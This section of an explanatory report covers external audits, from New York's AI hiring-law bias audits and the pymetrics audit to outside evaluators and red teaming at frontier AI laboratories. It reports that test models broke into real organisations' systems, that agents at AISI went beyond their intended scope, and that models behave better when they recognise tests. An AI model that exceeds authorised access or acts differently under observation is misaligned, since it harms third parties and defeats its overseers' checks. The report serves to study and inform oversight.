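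### The Comptroller's review and the position in 2026

In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of the city's enforcement of the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that he found it "ineffective", partly because the department handled complaints badly and made mistakes when checking employers' compliance. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), his staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, while the department had found one.

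The word "possible" is important because of null compliance. A company with no posted report may have nothing to report. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular difficulty when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or publish an audit. Applicants who don't know that a program rejected them have no reason to complain, so a department that waits for complaints will miss many of the employers that disclose nothing.

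The review made 13 recommendations, and the department agreed to adopt most of them, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In early 2026, lawyers and advisers who sell help with compliance were telling employers to expect stricter checks. Stricter checks would probably lead more employers to publish reports, but the department still couldn't fine an employer for a tool that the definition leaves out, or for a low impact ratio.

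### How Northeastern University audited pymetrics

A voluntary audit of pymetrics, an American start-up, predated the law and examined the software itself much more closely. The company sold a screening service based on 12 computer games derived from psychological studies. Typically, 50 to 100 of a client's best employees in a particular job played the games. pymetrics then trained a model to identify applicants who played similarly and recommend them for interview.

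Before releasing a model, pymetrics tested it on a separate group of players, usually more than 10,000, who had given their sex and race. The company claimed that every model it released had an impact ratio of at least 0.8, both when the top half of players passed and when only the top 30% did. It hired computer scientists at Northeastern University to check its process. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes the contract, signed in March 2020, and the audit that summer.

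They agreed on five questions:

1. Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly?
2. Do the models use race or sex directly as an input?
3. Could faulty or dishonest data from a client get a biased model past the test?
4. Does the company have safeguards against mistakes or misconduct by its own staff?
5. Do its assumptions in preparing the data distort the test?

The auditors spent a day learning how pymetrics operated. They then received internal manuals, source code and records from seven completed client projects, including the full data for one. They worked on a virtual machine that the company provided, and later watched one of its data scientists build and release a model. The company chose which projects to share and said it had picked five of them at random, so the auditors had to trust that the material was representative.

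pymetrics paid for the audit. The auditors worried that a fee would make them look biased, but also that working for free would set a precedent that only well-funded people could follow. The money went to the university as a grant, and all of it arrived before the auditors delivered their findings. pymetrics didn't know in advance which tests they would run.

The contract gave the auditors far more freedom to publish than a typical security firm has. Only source code, data and internal manuals were confidential. The auditors had to give pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem before discussing it publicly, and the company could review their documents, but the auditors had the final say over the text. They posted the contract and the budget online. Four of the paper's eight authors are pymetrics employees, which weakens the appearance of independence. The paper states, however, that these employees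 did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results.

### The result, and whether the question was too narrow

pymetrics passed. The code calculated the ratios correctly, the models did not use race or sex as inputs, and the auditors could not get a biased model past the test by manipulating a client's data.

The company required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist to keep its staff from uploading a model without running the bias test. The software itself did not prevent this, but the auditors considered the company's approach reasonable.

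The auditors did the most statistical work on the last question. Some players skip games, and pymetrics filled in each missing value with the median for all players. The auditors found that missing data was more common in some demographic groups than in others, so using the median could have hidden a bias. When they filled the gaps in other ways and retested the model, the ratios barely changed except at very strict pass marks.

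The auditors could not directly check whether the 10,000 or so test players resembled the people who would apply for a given job. pymetrics says it tests its models again on real applicants, but that testing was outside the audit's scope.

An obvious criticism of the pymetrics audit is that it checked whether the company kept its promise but not whether the promise was the right one. The auditors agreed beforehand not to question the four-fifths rule, and they did not examine whether the games predict job performance. They also left out combined groups such as Black women, for whom a model can do badly even if its ratios for women and for Black applicants are acceptable. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, which examines early audits of hiring systems and the incentives behind them, warns that fairer hiring is not guaranteed without meaningful standards.

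Wilson and colleagues defend the scope on several grounds. An auditor needs a clear criterion before starting, and federal regulators had proposed the four-fifths rule. Regulators did not recognise combined groups, so a company that gave up some predictive accuracy to treat those groups more equally might have faced a legal challenge. The auditors, who are computer scientists, also felt unqualified to judge the games. They list the exclusions and describe the games' validity as an open question.

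The defence is convincing for the choice of criterion, since checking a company's specific claim is useful and the paper makes clear which claim it checked. It is less convincing for the games, because the team could have brought in an occupational psychologist or asked pymetrics to publish the validation studies it had shown them in confidence. They only encouraged pymetrics to publish them. An employer that saw "passed an independent audit" in an advertisement might well assume that somebody had checked whether the games worked.

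New York's later rules require audits to cover the combined groups that this audit left out, and normally to use data from real applicants. They don't require anyone to read the code or try to cheat the bias test. An employer could pay for both kinds of audit and still not know whether the people its software rejected would have done the job better than the people it hired.

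## Outside evaluators hired by frontier AI laboratories

Frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have mostly hired outside evaluators by choice, whereas some New York employers hire bias auditors because a law requires it. Before a release, the laboratories want to know what the new model could help someone do, such as break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, and whether its safeguards work.

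*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the London defence and security think tank RUSI, describes several of these evaluators. METR tests how well models carry out substantial general tasks, Apollo Research looks for models that covertly pursue goals of their own, and Irregular tests how well models can attack computer systems. Governments also test models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed 30 between 2023 and 2025.

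The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the laboratories' industry body, says outside evaluators can confirm a laboratory's own results, apply independent methods, or supply expertise the laboratory lacks. The Forum writes of using them "where appropriate", which leaves that decision to each laboratory.

### How OpenAI sets up external red teaming

OpenAI has paid or invited outsiders to attack its models since launching the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the process from the client's side.

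OpenAI's staff choose the first areas to test, because they have seen the early results and know what the model should be able to do. Ideally, they attach a question to each area about who could harm whom, and how, then look for testers suited to those areas. The priorities included natural science, hacking and signs that the model might seek power for GPT-4, and misleading images and bias for DALL-E 3. The testers may be individual experts, academic groups or specialist firms. They start from OpenAI's list and can add to it, much as the testers in Singapore's pilot started from the deployer's list of risks.

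OpenAI next decides which version the testers will see. Each has drawbacks:

| Version | What testers can learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, no safeguards | What the model can do when nothing restrains it | It is hard to use and may not show everything the finished model can do |
| Before release, some safeguards | Whether the model itself refuses harmful requests | It isn't as safe as the product will be |
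| Before release, model and system safeguards | Whether the filters around the model also work | It may lack the monitoring and enforcement of the live product |
| After release | How the whole product stands up to attack | The public already has it |

A laboratory that wants to know the worst its model could do needs to test a version from near the top of the table. But further training before release may make the results obsolete.

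The testers get instructions and access to the model. A direct connection lets them send prompts automatically, while the ordinary product shows them what a user would see. They record each prompt and answer, rate the risk and explain the rating. OpenAI's staff then decide whether the answer breaks a company policy or whether they need a new one. The staff also turn good prompts into automated tests. For example, testers of GPT-4o found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked, and OpenAI built a safeguard and a test for this.

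The voice example is good evidence that outside testers can change a product. But Ahmad and colleagues all wrote as the client. Like Microsoft's red team, they report selected successes without saying how many problems were found or fixed.

They also treat disclosure as the developer's choice. OpenAI publishes some details in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Ahmad and colleagues say that independent testers strengthen trust by reducing conflicts of interest, but that testers can have a conflict of their own, since seeing a model early can benefit their research or business. They conclude that red teaming also needs thresholds set by someone outside the company. Without these, a tester can report that a model gave dangerous help, but the company alone decides how much of it is acceptable.

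### SecureBio's four days

SecureBio is a non-profit that evaluates what models can do in biology. It follows principles that expand on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. The standard covers minimum working conditions for evaluators and includes questions about those conditions and about conflicts of interest.

According to SecureBio's answers in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), OpenAI agreed to five business days of testing before the release of its Astra model. According to the AEF-1 standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its work to fit the agreed period, but then got only four days.

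OpenAI's disclosure is unflattering but useful, because it shows how little time the outside biologists had to test Astra. OpenAI could have truthfully announced only that they had tested it, and readers would have had no reason to suspect that the time was short. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, and he expects the problem to get worse.

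The version of the model tested also limits what an evaluator can conclude. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers an earlier OpenAI model, which SecureBio's virologists and other specialists questioned manually. They found it gave experts meaningful help with tasks that have both peaceful and harmful uses, although people still had to supply judgement. Without the safeguards OpenAI places on access to the model, its answers occasionally included potentially hazardous information.

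That finding makes the safeguards very important, but SecureBio tested them only after OpenAI had released the model to a limited group. A limited release is less risky than a public one, but the first customers already had access when SecureBio produced this part of the "pre-release" evidence.

More time would not solve every problem with evaluation. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much about a model outside the settings where it was tested. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise tests and behave better during them. Conrad Stosz, chair of the AI Evaluator Forum, still considers evaluation results among the best evidence of safety the industry has.

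### Secrets on both sides

Laboratories want to keep unreleased models from leaking, and evaluators want to keep their questions private. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) summarises a technical report on this problem by Andrew Trask of OpenMined and 29 others. An evaluator who tests a model over the laboratory's own connection sends the laboratory every question in readable form. If the laboratory later trained on those questions, even by accident, high scores on them would mean little.

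The laboratory could instead give the evaluator the model's weights (its parameters) to run the test in private. Trask and colleagues know of no laboratory that has done this to protect a benchmark. They describe a live evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite intended to get around the problem. Google presented that model as the cheapest in its family, so the trial doesn't show that a laboratory would take part with its most valuable model.

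Hurel and colleagues examine the laboratory's side of the problem. They list seven security risks that come with outside access:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities, for example by training a copy on its answers
- manipulation of the model
- jailbreaks and other ways past its safety rules
- accidental exposure
- stolen or misused login credentials
- access that continues after it should have ended

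The report's access–risk matrix sets these risks against six kinds of access, which range from sending the model queries to inspecting its internals, its training data or the computers it runs on. It rates the severity of each combination. For instance, a tester who can only send queries might discover a jailbreak and let it leak, but can't steal the weights. The report then proposes technical, procedural and contractual controls, and assigns responsibility for each to the laboratory, the evaluator or both. The general principles, such as giving people only the access they need and ending it on a fixed date, are familiar from ordinary security.

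According to Bug's *Sigurnosno testiranje umjetne inteligencije postaje noćna mora*, a summary in the Croatian technology press, some of the report's biggest risks are just as ordinary. They include stolen or poorly handled credentials and users with too many privileges. This is fairly good news, because companies already know how to deal with these risks.

The severity ratings deserve caution. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative, and based the matrix on three workshops and on consultations, involving 39 experts in total. Google supported the project, and the participants included evaluators and people from the laboratories. A laboratory reluctant to grant deep access could cite the matrix to justify refusing, though the report's stated aim is to make such access easier to grant.

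The seven risks also mostly concern harm to the laboratory's model, rather than harm the model might do to third parties during a test. The report came out in May 2026 and thanks Irregular's chief technology officer, Omer Nevo, among other experts. That same month, one of Google's models got into the systems of three real companies during a test that Irregular ran.

### Tests that reached real organisations

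Irregular's tests included "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into an invented company's network and find a hidden piece of information. The laboratories told their models that they had no internet access, but the machines were online, and a few models attacked real organisations that they mistook for part of the exercise.

For about three months, nobody noticed that Anthropic's models had got into the systems of three organisations during test runs involving Irregular's test environment. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a different test and reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Anthropic responded by searching the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the search began on 23 July, and Anthropic stopped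 all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found six runs, the earliest from April, in which three of its models had got into the organisations' systems. In the worst case, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

The other laboratories' cases came out one at a time:

| Laboratory | Explanation for the open connection | Who told whom | Public statement |
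|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A "misunderstanding" with Irregular | Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI | A misconfigured test environment | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | A misconfiguration by Irregular | Irregular told Meta | 5 August |
| Google | Someone switched it on by mistake, according to press reports | Irregular told Google in late July | September |

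*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told all four laboratories about the problem in late July. Anthropic says the client found the problem and told Irregular. This is consistent with Irregular's statement that it contained the problem after working on it with a customer.

Google waited longest to speak publicly about its cases. Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian's, says the company confirmed them after the Wall Street Journal revealed them. Google said it had made sure that the three affected companies knew, but saw no need for a public statement because its model had done them no damage. It also said the model stopped each time it identified a company as real. Antena 3 attributes the Hugging Face attack to Irregular's tests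 as well, but OpenAI (2026) says that attack was separate.

On 7 August a journalist asked Irregular whether any other clients had the same problem, and a spokesperson declined to go into details (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Irregular had already told Google by then. It may have owed its client confidentiality, as security firms usually do. The public learned of Google's cases from a newspaper about six weeks later.

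OpenAI's statement of 4 August also covers a test by AISI, in which the boundary failed in a different way. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It told them which networks they could attack and named some systems that were off limits, but did not say what they could do on the open internet. In 19 cases, agents went beyond what AISI had intended. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another laboratory's models. AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the test began, and staff contained the problem within about an hour. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August.

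### Who was responsible

The companies' accounts of the same open connection place the blame differently. Meta's spokesperson, quoted in Griffin and Metz's *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, called it a misconfiguration by Irregular. OpenAI mentioned a misconfiguration without saying whose it was. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding between the two companies and said it would handle the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

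Anthropic's account seems the most informative. Irregular built the environment, while Anthropic wrote the prompt that told the model it had no internet access. Both could do their parts as planned and still give the model false information, because neither checked that the prompt was true. Anthropic says that pre-test validation of every route to the internet could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

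Irregular also gave its fictional company a name that belonged to a real website. Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it normally checks for this but missed an obscure site. It adds that the model's instructions included the target's internal addresses. Anthropic points out that the prompt set no limits on where to look. Both can be true, since telling a model where to find something doesn't forbid it to look elsewhere.

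The failures were hard to detect by having people read the records. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to deliver results from thousands of simulations, and says that fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations went wrong. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are about one in 23,500. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those records at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six.

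Irregular explains that its logs are full of suspicious activity because its models are there to attack things, which is a fair point about activity inside the simulation. But if everyone believes a test is sealed off, any traffic to the outside world is a warning sign, and software can check for it without analyzing the attack. When a test deliberately allows internet access, as AISI's does, suspicious traffic is much harder to distinguish from permitted traffic.

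Irregular and its critics also disagree about how many incidents there were. The firm says all the disclosures concern one underlying issue from "a single evaluation scenario", but Anthropic says each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record, "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident." He is surely right from the point of view of the affected organisations, since each suffered a separate intrusion.

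Irregular also wrote that it had waited to publish its August account until "all relevant customers" had commented publicly, but Google commented in September. Perhaps Irregular counted only the customers that intended to comment.

One mistake affected four laboratories because they all used the same firm, which is the kind of dependence AIUC warned about.

OpenAI promised to review how it agrees with outside testers on scope, isolation, monitoring, stop conditions and incident reporting. Penetration testers put much of this in their rules of engagement. Irregular plans to document each test's set-up with its customers and to recheck invented names before every run. Anthropic was discussing an independent review with METR, which would get all the transcripts and access to the models involved.

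### The dispute over independence

METR also depends on the laboratories. NPR reports that it takes no payment from AI companies, but it gets to work with unreleased models and use AI products without paying for all the computing power. METR has disclosed that these benefits give it a reason to keep relations cordial. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories to get more work.

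This suggests money is only part of the problem. An evaluator can refuse a laboratory's fees, but it can't test an unreleased model unless the laboratory gives it access. Researchers without a contract avoid the pressure to please a client, but they normally have to wait for the model's release and have little legal protection even then.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California Assembly, described the same pressure in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. She said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." She also worries that companies may test models for show, and asks what evaluators leave out. She and Saurous describe an incentive to soften reports, but neither identifies a particular report that was softened. An outsider would find one hard to recognise, because the published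 results alone don't show what was omitted.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the laboratories "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. The EU's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but doesn't require them to.

Several people have proposed changing who pays evaluators. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the current arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 crisis, as Lenny Zeltser did in his criticism of AIUC-1. She proposes paying evaluators from a common fund supported by companies and governments, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. The fund would stop a laboratory from rewarding a lenient evaluator with higher fees. METR takes no fees, so the fund would change its position only if the laboratories also gave up the power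 to choose who gets access.

In a September letter on access, more than 200 researchers and evaluators said they want evaluators to have full control over what they publish and to disclose their conflicts of interest. They also suggested that each laboratory admit several evaluation groups and give them the same access as its own safety staff. A laboratory that dropped a severe critic would then still face scrutiny from the other groups, and readers could compare the groups' reports.

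Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says companies that hire assessors only to satisfy a law tend to do the minimum, which makes it harder for the assessors to win support for deeper changes. New York's bias audits seem to support this, since an employer can comply by publishing a table of ratios. But OpenAI gave SecureBio four days under a voluntary system, so even the minimum under a well-written law could be an improvement.

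### Evaluators inside the laboratory

In mid-September, Anthropic announced what NPR calls the field's first embedded evaluation partnership. Staff from the consulting firm Accenture will work at Anthropic with access much like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he is interested in a similar arrangement. On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document that includes a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The pledge is weaker than an embedded partnership, because an outside evaluator with four days and a direct connection would satisfy it.

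Embedding evaluators in a laboratory should help most with time and information. An evaluator who is there during training learns about a model earlier than ten days before its release, and can see results that the laboratory would never put in a system card. But evaluators who work alongside laboratory staff for a year may come to share their views, which the accountants' standard calls a familiarity threat.

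Accenture also has a more obvious conflict of interest, because it already works with another part of Anthropic to promote the laboratory's products to businesses. If its evaluators reported that a model was unsafe, they could hurt their own firm's sales. This doesn't mean they would hide a problem, and a large firm can keep its teams apart. But according to NPR, neither company's press release mentioned the conflict, and Anthropic didn't answer NPR's questions.

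### California's laws and its expert group

California already had a law on frontier models, SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the laws in Illinois (SB 315) and New York as similar. Similar laws can still differ on whether an outsider must check what a developer publishes, which matters most to evaluators.

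In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws about evaluators. SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a framework for "independent verification organizations" that assess the safety of AI systems and models. AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. McNerney said laws like his would put companies "on notice" that people who understand the technology will evaluate them.

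Neither law appears to require a laboratory to hire anyone, and neither will have much effect soon. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that the state must publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the register by 1 December 2027. Newsom set those dates in an order that sped up the work. In the same order, he asked for advice by 16 November on whether to require on-site auditors at the laboratories and outside checks of their safety filings.

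Newsom published the advice on 18 November. Four experts worked on it, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who studies how to design legal and technical systems for AI. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set baseline standards, and that laboratories would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order a model to be shut down immediately in an emergency.

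CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists proposals under which California would license auditors and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or technical skill. The state would also consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself. Assigning evaluations would be a much bigger change than licensing, because an evaluator would no longer need a laboratory's goodwill to get the next job.

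Another proposal would fund CalCompute, a planned public cloud computing service, through a surcharge on the fees laboratories pay to auditors. The surcharge would make each audit more expensive, so it could discourage laboratories from buying more auditing than the law requires.

The group would also cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. This could leave a gap, because a developer can't report an incident it hasn't heard about. AISI noticed its problem on 28 July but didn't tell OpenAI until six days later. Evaluators would need their own deadline. Irregular's tests suggest that a licence should also require the auditor to show that its own test environment is secure.

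None of this is law yet. California's legislators can introduce bills based on the advice from 7 December.
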